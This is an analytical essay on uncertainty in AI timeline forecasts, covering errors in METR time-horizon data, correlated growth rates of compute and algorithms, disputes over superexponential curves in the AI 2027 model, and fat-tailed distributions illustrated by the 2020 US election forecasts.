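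In that example, the error also makes the current horizon too long, so the forecaster underestimates the distance to the milestone and overestimates the speed of progress. If the milestone is tasks that take 2,000 hours, the measured figures imply a wait of 3.7 years. Correcting only the current horizon raises this to 4.2 years, and correcting the doubling time as well raises it to 7.3. A simulation that draws the current horizon and the doubling time independently would rarely combine the two errors, even though a single mistake about long tasks produces both.

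The bias could also go the other way. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short relative to those for easier tasks, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the necessary data.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial check because it scores AI models without using human completion times. It introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using results for 179 models across 38 benchmarks. The models' scores also rise faster from about April 2024, so mistaken task lengths probably do not explain all of the apparent acceleration.

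Converting the scores into hours weakens the check. Ho and colleagues did this by fitting their scores to METR's time horizons, and the two measures matched closely. Extending the trend then gave a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028. But any error in METR's times for long tasks carries over into the conversion, so the 17-week figure is not independent support for METR's trend.

### Drawing two growth rates together

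Models based on effective compute have a similar problem with their growth rates. In the example from the first section, effective compute had to grow by 5.5 orders of magnitude. Computing power contributed 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and better algorithms 0.5, so the total was 1.1 a year and the growth would take 5 years. Suppose each rate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real uncertainty.

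The uncertainty about the total speed also depends on the correlation between the two rates, which runs from −1 (always in opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together):

variance of the speed = 0.2² + 0.2² + 2 × correlation × 0.2 × 0.2

The table shows the results for three correlations. The median wait is 5 years in every row.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the speed | 80% range for the wait | Chance of 4 years or less | Chance of more than 8 years |
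|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 3.5 to 9.0 years | 23% | 14% |
| 0 | 0.28 | 3.8 to 7.5 years | 17% | 7% |
| −0.8 | 0.13 | 4.4 to 5.9 years | 1.5% | under 0.1% |

A modeller who draws the rates independently when their true correlation is 0.8 assigns half the correct probability to a wait of more than 8 years. If the true correlation is −0.8, the modeller's range is more than twice as wide as it should be. Compared with independent draws, a correlation of 0.8 moves the late end of the range 1.5 years later but the early end only 0.3 years earlier, because the wait is calculated by dividing by the speed.

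The published median and the two growth rates are not enough to determine which row applies. Choosing a row also requires considering why the rates might be correlated. Future events could raise or lower both rates, and, separately, mistakes about past progress could affect the estimates of both.

### What would move both rates in the same direction

Funding is the clearest common cause. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The investors who fund this spending also pay researchers' salaries. If they invested less, training runs would grow more slowly and companies could afford fewer people to improve the algorithms.

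Researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms, and some timeline models include this link in their equations. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE both treat computing power for experiments as an input to research, which then makes software more efficient. If computing power grows more slowly in one of their simulations, software tends to improve more slowly too, even when the modeller draws every parameter independently. In the AI Futures Model, a shortage of computing power for experiments can also slow research.

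The AI Futures Model's designers implicitly assume that progress in training data is proportional to progress in algorithms, which makes the two perfectly correlated. Their simulations therefore can't include a data shortage while algorithms keep improving at full speed. Eli Lifland, one of the designers, guessed in December 2025 that modelling data separately would make the forecast dates a bit later.

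Cotra's biological anchors calculation uses a single projection of what developers can afford each year, so errors in the projected spending, hardware prices and algorithms do not widen its timeline distribution, whether or not they are correlated.

Faster growth in computing power could also speed up algorithmic progress if new algorithms save proportionally more computation in large training runs than in small ones. Ho and colleagues raised this possibility but did not have enough data to test it, so they assumed that the proportional savings are the same at every scale.

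### Why estimation errors can cancel

Estimates of past progress tend to have errors in opposite directions, because researchers often measure algorithmic progress as the part of AI's improvement that computing power does not explain. Ho and colleagues start from the equation

capability = k × log(training computation) + b

where k is how much capability extra computation buys and b is the quality of the algorithms. Computation and algorithms have improved over the same years, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. To separate them, the researchers compared models within three families from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Meta used the same methods and data within each family, so the differences in capability should come from computation. This gave an average k of 0.168. They then calculated b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year, which means that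 the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

The leading models' scores rose by 0.55 a year. With the same k, that is equivalent to roughly a 26-fold annual increase in effective compute, made up of sixfold progress in algorithms and about 4.5-fold growth in training computation. If training computation really grew only threefold a year, algorithms must have improved about ninefold, because the scores still imply a 26-fold total. When both rates are in orders of magnitude, overestimating one means underestimating the other by the same amount, so their errors have a correlation of −1.

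An error in k does not cancel in this way. Each family has only four models, and the estimates of k range from 0.12 to 0.20. Mainly for that reason, Ho and colleagues put annual algorithmic progress anywhere between no improvement and a factor of 50. If k were 0.12, effective compute would grow nearly 100-fold a year instead of 26-fold.

Whether this changes the forecast date depends on how the forecaster measures the distance. If the milestone is a capability score and the forecaster uses k to convert the remaining gap into effective compute, a lower k increases the distance and the speed in the same proportion, so the date stays the same. If the distance comes from another source, such as an estimate based on the human brain, only the speed changes. A gap of 5.5 orders of magnitude would then take 3.9 years to close at the lower speed and 2.8 years at the higher one.

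### When public estimates of compute are too high

A recent disclosure suggests that outsiders have made errors of this kind. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have typically been too high. He said that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities.

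The effect on a timeline model depends on whether outsiders overestimated computation by a larger factor for newer Claude models than for older ones. If the factor was constant, they got the level of computation wrong but its growth rate right. If the factor grew, they also overestimated the growth of computation and underestimated algorithmic progress. An upper limit on one year's models is not enough to tell which happened.

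Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, had guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations for the initial training of its Opus 4 series. In the discussion under a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he worked out how the true figure could be a quarter of that by changing several assumptions at once, including the number of chips, how efficiently they ran, the precision of the arithmetic and the size of the model. He had inferred these from one another, so a correction to one affected the rest. He also cut his forecast for a leading model of 2027 to a quarter, from 6 × 10^27 operations to 1.5 × 10^27. Dividing both figures by four leaves the growth between them unchanged.

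Nesov also noted that Kaplan's limit covers most of the year's models, so the largest ones may have exceeded it. Another commenter suggested two possible conclusions, that frontier models need less computation than people thought and that algorithmic advances come more easily.

A forecaster who draws only the first conclusion could get the wrong date. Suppose the news lowers the estimated growth of computing power in the illustrative example from 0.6 orders of magnitude a year to 0.4. If the estimate for algorithms stays at 0.5, the wait rises from 5 years to 6.1. But if the forecaster calculated algorithmic progress as the progress that computing power did not explain, that estimate should rise to 0.7, which keeps the wait at 5 years.

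The result also depends on what forecasters count as training computation. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also had nearly equal losses, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. Kaplan attributes large gains of this kind to reinforcement learning, which also uses computation. A forecaster who counts only pretraining would classify that extra computation as algorithmic progress, and so underestimate how fast computation grows and overestimate how fast algorithms improve.

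### When the split matters

Both kinds of correlation can be present at once. Suppose half the variance in each growth rate comes from uncertainty about future funding, which moves both rates equally, and the other half from uncertainty about how to divide past progress between them. The positive and negative correlations cancel to zero, and the 80% range is 3.8 to 7.5 years, as in the table. If AI companies then published exact figures for their past training runs, the uncertainty about dividing past progress would disappear. Each rate would be more certain, but the range for the arrival date would stay the same, because errors in that division cancel in the total.

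That holds only while computing power and algorithms keep growing in the same proportions. Growth in computing power may slow first. Suppose past growth was 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, and forecasters disagree about whether computing power contributed 0.6 or 0.4 orders of magnitude of that. Both views imply a wait of 5 years if nothing changes. If the growth of computing power halves while algorithms continue at their old rate, the waits are 6.9 years on the first view and 6.1 on the second. If computing power stops growing, they are 11 years and 7.9.

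## Uncertainty about the shape of the growth curve

The shape of the growth curve is the clearest case of structural uncertainty in timeline models. A forecaster could know the current time horizon and its doubling time exactly and still get the date wrong, because the doubling time may change. Several curves fit the past measurements about equally well but lead to dates years apart.

### Three curves from the same starting point

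Growth is exponential if every doubling takes the same time. It is faster than exponential, or "superexponential", if each doubling takes less time than the one before, and slower than exponential if each takes more.

Suppose the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction s less time than the one before it. The second then takes d(1 − s) months, the third d(1 − s)², and so on. The total is

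time for n doublings = d × (1 − (1 − s)^n) ÷ s

When s is zero, growth is exponential and the total time is d × n. A negative s means each doubling takes longer than the one before. The table shows the total time in months when the first doubling takes 4 months.

| Doublings | s = 0.1 | s = 0 | s = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 8 | 8.4 |
| 7 | 21 | 28 | 38 |
| 14 | 31 | 56 | 112 |

Seven doublings raise a horizon of 16 hours to about 2,000 hours, or one working year, and 14 raise it to about 130 working years. The second seven doublings take 10 months if s is 0.1 and more than six years if s is −0.1.

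If the first doubling of the horizon takes 4 months (d) and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (s = 0.1), infinitely many doublings fit into d ÷ s, or 40 months. The formula therefore gives an infinite horizon at 40 months and has no meaning after that.

The curves are hard to tell apart at first. After one year, the horizon has grown by a factor of 10.5, 8 or 6.7, depending on s. METR says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction and are wider for recent models, so one year of measurements could easily fit all three curves. After three years, the factors are 3.8 million, 512 and 106.

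### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027, together with a timeline model. The model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the best engineers' coding work much faster and more cheaply. One version extended METR's trend for the 80% time horizon, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes that took 4.5 months to double for the first time. The modellers gave nearly half the probability to exponential growth and about as much to a superexponential curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (s = 0.1).

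*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, examines the equations and the code. One objection was that nothing justified choosing this curve over the many others that grow faster than exponentially. One of the modellers' arguments for it was that companies now release models sooner after training them. But shorter delays make progress look faster than it is, and Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, agreed to drop the argument.

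The modellers had also guessed that going from week-long tasks to year-long tasks might be about half as hard as going from hour-long tasks to week-long tasks. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53, so the guess matches s = 0.1. The critic doubted the guess because AI systems learn from examples, and there are far fewer tutorials for year-long projects than for short tasks.

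To show how little the data constrained the growth curve, titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements, of which there were only 11. Both curves had three adjustable parameters, grew faster than exponentially, and fitted almost equally well. But by 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Another objection was that the starting horizon does not affect when the horizon becomes infinite. This happens after d ÷ s months, which is 45 months with the AI 2027 values, whether the horizon starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond. A Reddit user who changed the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds found that the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median was 2035. The modellers also treated the starting horizon and s as exactly known.

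The model also fitted the past poorly. It assumed that AI was speeding up AI research, so even its "exponential" option grew faster than exponentially. When run backwards, it implied that AI progress had become 66% faster since 2022, but one of the modellers had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic research by only 3–30%. The superexponential option also did not match METR's earlier measurements.

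The modellers replied later that year. They traced the poor fit largely to a bug in how the code raised the speed of research from 1.1 times normal to 8.5 times, the speed when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the code gave 3.06, the geometric mean of the two speeds. The modellers had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains above normal speed, 0.1 and 7.5, which gives a gain of 0.87 and so a speed of 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median arrival date about nine months later. After all the corrections prompted by this critique and another, Lifland's median for this version moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

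They admitted that their original reasoning had been underdeveloped, but concluded that they should have given superexponential growth more weight. Their main argument was that if a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length, exponential growth cannot describe the whole path, because it never reaches an infinite horizon at finite compute. They also argued that very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these would improve on all long tasks at once.

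They replied that anyone who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI already is. In the example with a 4-month doubling, starting one doubling lower would make the first doubling take 4.4 months and delay everything after it by that much.

The critic also wrote that people should not base life decisions on such a poorly supported model. The modellers answered that people have to make these decisions anyway, such as whether to go to law school, and that intuition combined with a flawed model is better than intuition alone.

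### Which objections succeeded

The objection about past data was valid, and fixing the bug alone lengthened the forecast wait by about a third. But the fix also made the superexponential option match the earlier measurements much better and the exponential option match them worse, so the objection did not count against superexponential growth. The modellers attributed this result to luck, since they had not checked the fit before publishing.

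The nanosecond example overstates the problem, because nobody who believed in such a low starting point would keep the same doubling time. But the problem remains in a milder form if METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be. A 16-hour horizon would then really be 8 hours, with the same doubling time. With s at 0.1, that correction delays a 2,000-hour horizon by less than two months, compared with four months under exponential growth. A forecast that uses this curve therefore depends less on the current horizon and more on the doubling time and s.

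The argument about infinite horizons supports faster growth at some point, but does not establish when that growth begins or how large s is. It also requires an AI whose success rate eventually stops falling on longer tasks. In METR's success curve, any AI that keeps getting worse as tasks get longer has a finite horizon, however capable it is. The original AI 2027 write-up made the same point and called it unclear whether AI would ever reach an infinite horizon. In their reply, the modellers said they thought it likely.

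The value of s still came mostly from intuition. Lifland guessed how hard successive doublings would be, and his guesses suggested that the curve bends too sharply at short horizons and should start to bend substantially only at horizons of weeks to months. The modellers kept the curve because they found no equally simple one that matched his guesses better, and they chose a median of 0.08 for s in their next model.

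Their case for modelling is strong in that publishing the code let an outsider find the bug, and nobody can check an intuition that way. But it does not justify the narrowness of the original forecast, which treated s as known.

### One parameter and 22 years

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 has a parameter called the "doubling difficulty growth factor". It works like 1 − s, but applies to the effective compute each doubling requires rather than the months it takes. METR reported in a January 2026 note that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on how quickly horizon growth will speed up.

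Uncertainty about the current doubling time usually matters less than uncertainty about s. In the example with 14 doublings, lengthening the first doubling from 4 months to 5 adds 14 months to the exponential forecast, while changing s from 0.1 to −0.1 lengthens the forecast by 81 months.

A modeller can give s a probability distribution, as the AI Futures Project now does, so that the forecast includes curves that bend by different amounts. This turns part of the structural uncertainty into parameter uncertainty. The rest remains because every simulated curve still belongs to one family, in which difficulty changes by a fixed fraction from one doubling to the next. That family excludes, for example, curves with a sudden change of pace.

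### Tests on held-out data

One way to choose between curves is to test how well they predict data left out of the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes such a test of eight curves. The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of a series and measured its error on later results, mainly those from the next six months. They then added one more observation and repeated the process.

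The analysis used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. The simplest candidate curve was a single straight line, which for METR's data means that the time horizon grows exponentially. The steepest was a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date.

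On the first three measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single line predicted best, although the researchers had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Several upward-bending curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

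The result slightly favours a single change of pace over continuing acceleration. But a six-month test is weak evidence about which will happen next. If the current doubling time is 4 months, an exponential curve and a curve with s = 0.1 predict horizons six months ahead that differ by only 3%. None of the eight candidate curves gradually levels off, so the test could not have favoured one that does.

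Whether time horizons will level off is hard to test. The usual model for levelling off is the logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. METR does not fit one to time horizons because it sees no sign of a slowdown and because small changes in the early data would produce very different ceilings.

For a second version of the AI 2027 model, the modellers fitted a logistic curve to scores on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine learning research skills, with an assumed ceiling of 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it was close to the best score so far. The modellers had checked that ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference, but a ceiling of 1.4 would have kept the curve from ever reaching their target score of 1.5. In the simulation, the forecasters entered their own dates for reaching the target instead of using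 the fitted curve directly.

### How the measured doubling time has changed

In March 2025, METR first estimated a doubling time of about 7 months for leading models since 2019. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January after expanding its test from 170 tasks to 228. The table gives its doubling times in days.

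| Models released | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The two figures in the first row agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. In the other rows, the doubling time depends on the tasks as well as the period. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell by a fifth between the two versions, mainly because the new tasks lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 models by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

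In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues gave a doubling time of 3.6 months. That is about half the original estimate, but longer than the 2.9 months (89 days) that METR calculated in January for models since 2024. The tasks had changed again, so the two figures don't show that progress slowed, but they also don't show that the doubling time keeps falling.

The pace may also be very different outside METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's data on research work inside the company. He calculated that the extrapolated horizon at an 80% success rate was 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which was therefore about 12 minutes. OpenAI's figure had also grown much more slowly since June. Naam converted ECI scores into hours for his extrapolation, which may explain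 part of the gap.

### Why a faster pace does not reveal the curve

A shorter doubling time makes the trend steeper on a logarithmic scale, but the trend curves only if the doubling time keeps changing. In the formula, a doubling that begins after t months takes d − st months, where d is the initial doubling time and s is the amount it shrinks each month. With s at 0.1, the doubling time falls by 1.2 months every year. A fitted trend averages over that fall.

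Suppose the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months on average over two years. The doubling time may have been constant, or it may have fallen from 4.8 months to 2.4. The two paths start and end at the same horizons and differ by at most a factor of 1.5 in between, which is less than METR's usual error bars. Yet the next seven doublings would take 25 months on the first path and 12.5 on the second.

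The growth rate could also have changed once, when developers adopted a new training method, and stayed constant since. METR's original paper acknowledged that training models to act as agents might give a one-time boost, after which growth would slow again.

Part of the bend may come from the time-horizon scale. Fithian's difficulty curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a steadily improving AI would pass through that range quickly and its time horizon would seem to accelerate. On METR's expanded tasks, the horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so leading models crossed the range just as the trend steepened. This effect cannot explain the fast growth since then, because the curve is close to straight at longer times.

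Individual results have misled people in both directions. When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that its 80% time horizon was 25 minutes. A reader called this strong evidence against AI 2027's superexponential curve, which reached 4 hours by the end of 2025 on a widely shared graph. According to titotal, Lifland had confirmed that the graph was not generated by the model and gave only a rough sense of it. In January 2026, Cotra extrapolated the long-run trend, allowing for slightly faster growth, and forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at half that, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

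The strongest evidence for continuing acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a METR investigation which found that the company's AI capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous 12 months. The investigators thought AI's contribution to research was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Their reasoning is redacted, so outsiders can't check it.

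Doubling the pace halves d but does not determine s. Cotra argues that even keeping a faster pace constant requires growing help from AI, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner while the human workforce grows no faster than before. If the acceleration compounds instead, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, since AI is both more capable and improving faster than he had realised. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that. An explosion requires better AI to supply more research labour, the extra labour to produce more research, and the research to improve AI enough to repeat the cycle. The recent speedup suggests that better AI supplies much more research labour than he had thought. It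 also rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would have prevented even a doubling of the pace of progress, but such a shortage could still appear later.

The shape of the growth curve matters less for a nearby milestone. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line, with no further acceleration, and got a Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the parameters. They also ran the AI Futures Model, which includes the feedback from automation, and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median was February 2027, though part of the difference came from a higher estimate of AI's current research taste. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because growth from 1.2 to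 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs they had kept.

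## How much probability belongs in the tails

A forecaster can have the right central estimate and overall spread and still give far too little probability to the tails, the extreme outcomes at either end of the distribution. A fat tail gives these outcomes more probability than a normal curve would. Data help little in choosing between thin and fat tails, because extreme outcomes are rare.

### What a fat tail changes

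Student's t-distribution is a common fat-tailed alternative to the normal curve. It is also symmetric with a single peak, but it has an extra parameter, the degrees of freedom, and its tails get fatter as that number falls. The table compares the normal curve with a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. Misses are in scale units, which for the normal curve are standard deviations.

| Size of the miss, in either direction | Normal curve | Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom |
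|---|---|---|
| 1 unit or more | 32% | 37% |
| 2 units or more | 4.6% | 12% |
| 3 units or more | 0.27% | 4.0% |
| 4 units or more | about 1 in 16,000 | about 1 in 60 |

The curves give ordinary misses nearly the same probability, but a miss of four or more units is about 250 times as likely under the t-distribution as under the normal curve. This is partly because this t-distribution is wider overall, with a standard deviation of 1.4 units. If both curves have the same standard deviation, a miss of four or more standard deviations has a chance of about 1 in 200 under the t-distribution, still more than 70 times the normal figure.

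Fat tails also arise when a forecaster is unsure of the standard deviation. Suppose one election forecaster is certain that polling errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, which gives a miss of 12 points or more a 0.3% chance. Another thinks the standard deviation is equally likely to be 2 points or 5.3, which also gives 4 overall. The second forecaster's chance of a miss of 12 points or more is 1.2%, four times as high, although a miss of 4 points or more is less likely (25% instead of 32%). Real forecasters are also unsure of the standard deviation, because each election gives them only one draw of the shared error.

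### Thin tails at The Economist

Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, The Economist's model gave Joe Biden a 95% chance of winning the electoral college and a more than 99% chance of winning the popular vote. The modellers wondered whether those numbers were too close to 100%. In *Concerns with our Economist election forecast* (2020), they explained that their model drew its errors from normal distributions. Months earlier they had tried a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, found that it made little difference, and kept the normal distribution because it was simpler.

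At the time of that test, the model gave Biden about an 85% chance of winning. A candidate with that chance loses if the forecast misses by about one standard deviation, and at that distance the normal curve and the t-distribution are similar. By the end of the campaign, a tied popular vote was about three standard deviations from the forecast. At that distance, a normal curve gives a 99.9% chance of winning and the t-distribution gives 98%, so the risk of losing is 15 times higher under the t-distribution. The modellers cautioned that changing the error terms inside their model would not have moved its final forecast by that much, because the model has many other parts. In retrospect, they still thought they should have chosen the t-distribution.

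The modelers also thought they could have found the problem earlier. Because the polls had been stable for months, they could have simulated more months of stable polls, fitted the model to them, and seen its range narrow until it excluded a Biden defeat. Biden's actual share was near the bottom of their range.

### Wide tails with strange combinations

FiveThirtyEight made the opposite choice. Nate Silver favoured conservative assumptions about the tails, and his model gave unlikely outcomes more probability. It gave Biden a 3% chance of winning Alabama, treated a Trump win in California as possible, and included a scenario in which Biden won every state except New Jersey. Andrew Gelman, who worked on The Economist's model, thought some of these chances were too high. Stranger still, Trump had only a 60% chance of winning the election in the scenarios where he won California.

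A reader then pointed Gelman to a file of 40,000 simulated elections on FiveThirtyEight's website. The table shows some of what he found in the file and reported in *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020).

| Trump's chance of winning | If he wins | If he loses there | Correlation between the two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Wisconsin: 61% | 6% | 0.81 |
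| Pennsylvania | New Jersey: 39% | 13% | 0.43 |
| Alaska | New Jersey: 58% | 80% | 0.03 |
| Mississippi | Washington: 31% | 90% | −0.42 |

The first row is sensible, because Wisconsin and Pennsylvania are similar states and a surprise in one should usually come with a surprise in the other. The third row is not sensible, because in the roughly 1% of simulations where Trump won New Jersey, a safe Democratic state, he did worse than usual in Alaska, a state he was expected to carry. Someone who checked only the correlation between the two states would have missed this, because a correlation mostly describes the middle of a distribution, where nearly all the simulations are.

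Gelman objected to the negative correlation between Washington and Mississippi because the uncertainty comes from possible large polling errors and late swings in opinion, either of which would probably move both states in the same direction. The two states vote very differently, but forecasters already know this, so it is not a source of uncertainty.

He had first suspected that FiveThirtyEight added an independent fat-tailed error to each state's forecast. After looking at the simulations, he thought this was only part of the explanation, and that the low correlations had themselves widened the tails. State errors with low correlations mostly cancel in the national total, so a modeller who wants a certain amount of national uncertainty has to make each state more uncertain. For 50 states of equal size,

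national variance = state variance × (1 + 49 × correlation) ÷ 50

Each state must have a standard deviation of 2.2 points to produce a national standard deviation of 2 points if the correlation between states is 0.8, but 4.3 points if it is 0.2. A candidate who is 10 points short of winning a state then has less than a 1 in 250,000 chance of winning it if the correlation is 0.8, and a 1% chance if it is 0.2.

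Silver replied that his correlations came from detailed data on voters and that the critics had not read his methodology. He called their examples "more debatable than wrong" and his approach "directionally" right. Gelman answered that the direction was wrong, since a Trump win in New Jersey should raise his chance of winning Alaska. One reader defended FiveThirtyEight by arguing that national swings are limited in size, so a massive upset probably has a local cause. This argument could explain why a correlation fades in the tails, but not why it turns negative.

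Silver had a better case on the width of the tails. In South Dakota, which had very few polls, FiveThirtyEight gave Biden a 6% chance and The Economist less than 1%, so FiveThirtyEight's model allowed for a political realignment that The Economist's nearly ruled out. The Economist's modellers thought FiveThirtyEight's ranges for such states were too wide, but they also found it suspicious that their own ranges were about equally wide in all 50 states. Wide tails can be reasonable, but each simulated election in them also has to be plausible as a whole.

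### How dates get long tails

The tails of a timeline model's forecast depend on its equations as well as its inputs. Dividing by an uncertain speed lengthens the late tail. In the earlier example with independent growth rates, the speed is 1.1 orders of magnitude a year with a standard deviation of 0.28, and the median wait is 5 years. The shortest 1% of waits are under 3.1 years, about 2 years less than the median, while the longest 1% are over 12 years.

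Suppose the modeller replaces the normal curve for the speed with a t-distribution that has four degrees of freedom and the same scale. The 80% range for the wait hardly changes, from 3.8–7.5 years to 3.6–8.3 years. But the longest 1% of waits now exceed a century, and in most of those runs the speed is zero or negative, so the milestone never arrives. The shortest 1% of waits are now under 2.5 years instead of 3.1.

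Research feedback fattens the early tail. If the speed rises steadily with the distance covered and ends at m times its starting value,

years to go = (distance ÷ starting speed) × ln(m) ÷ (m − 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With m at 4, the wait falls from 5 years to 2.3. Without feedback, a 2.3-year wait would need a speed of 2.4 orders of magnitude a year, which is 4.5 standard deviations above the expected speed and occurs in fewer than 1 in 300,000 runs. If the modeller gives feedback of that strength a 10% chance, a wait of 2.3 years or less has a chance of about 5%. Doubt about one equation can therefore create a fat early tail even if every input has thin ones.

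Gelman's check applies to these tails too. A modeller can pick out the runs in which the milestone arrives after 2050 and look at what else happens in them. If algorithmic progress stalls in those runs while funding, staff and computing power keep growing quickly, the late tail may have a reasonable width even though the scenarios that produce it are implausible.

### One model, three late tails

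The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much tails can differ between people who use the same model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave a distribution for the arrival of an Automated Coder. They assumed that development would go as fast as technically feasible, so the late dates do not represent a deliberate slowdown.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
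|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The dates in the first column are within five months of each other and the medians within 26 months, but the dates in the last column span 40 years. The forecasters used the same equations but chose their own parameter values and their own weights for three methods of locating the milestone, then adjusted the results by hand.

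Their favourite method relies on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2 in August, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

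Even a low starting value leaves this simple model's forecast well before 2050. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for the August uplift, citing a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, an estimate METR thought was biased downward. Starting from 1.04 takes 8.9 doublings and gives the spring of 2030. Starting from 2, the model would give 2050 only if the doubling time averaged five and a half years instead of five months. Halstead's and Lifland's late tails therefore require either that the growth of uplift slows drastically or that the model is flawed in some way.

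### Adjusting for unknown flaws

Halstead used his judgment to adjust his forecast for errors he could not identify. His simulations gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. This roughly doubled his probability of a date after January 2035. The date by which he gave a 90% chance moved about 15 years, from soon after January 2035 to January 2050.

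Lifland also moved his forecast later because of possible limitations and mistakes in the model. He had done the same with the AI 2027 model, whose median for a superhuman coder was December 2028 while his own was 2030. By August 2026, he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the modellers had tested the new model more thoroughly. Kokotajlo instead made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's, because his three methods had given similar dates. He also moved it a month earlier because he judged that AI was progressing at about 75% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027.

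No data determine how large such an adjustment should be, but making no adjustment is also a judgment, because it assumes the model's equations are right. The modellers had recent evidence that the equations were incomplete. Until that summer, their simulations had ignored the time developers need to retrain a model before they benefit from a new algorithm. This omission made very fast progress after automation look too likely.

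The direction of the adjustment is harder to justify. An unknown flaw could make a forecast too early or too late. Lifland's experience with the previous model is some evidence for moving the forecast later, but a poll forecaster who subtracted the 2016 polling error from the 2018 polls would have relied on similar evidence.

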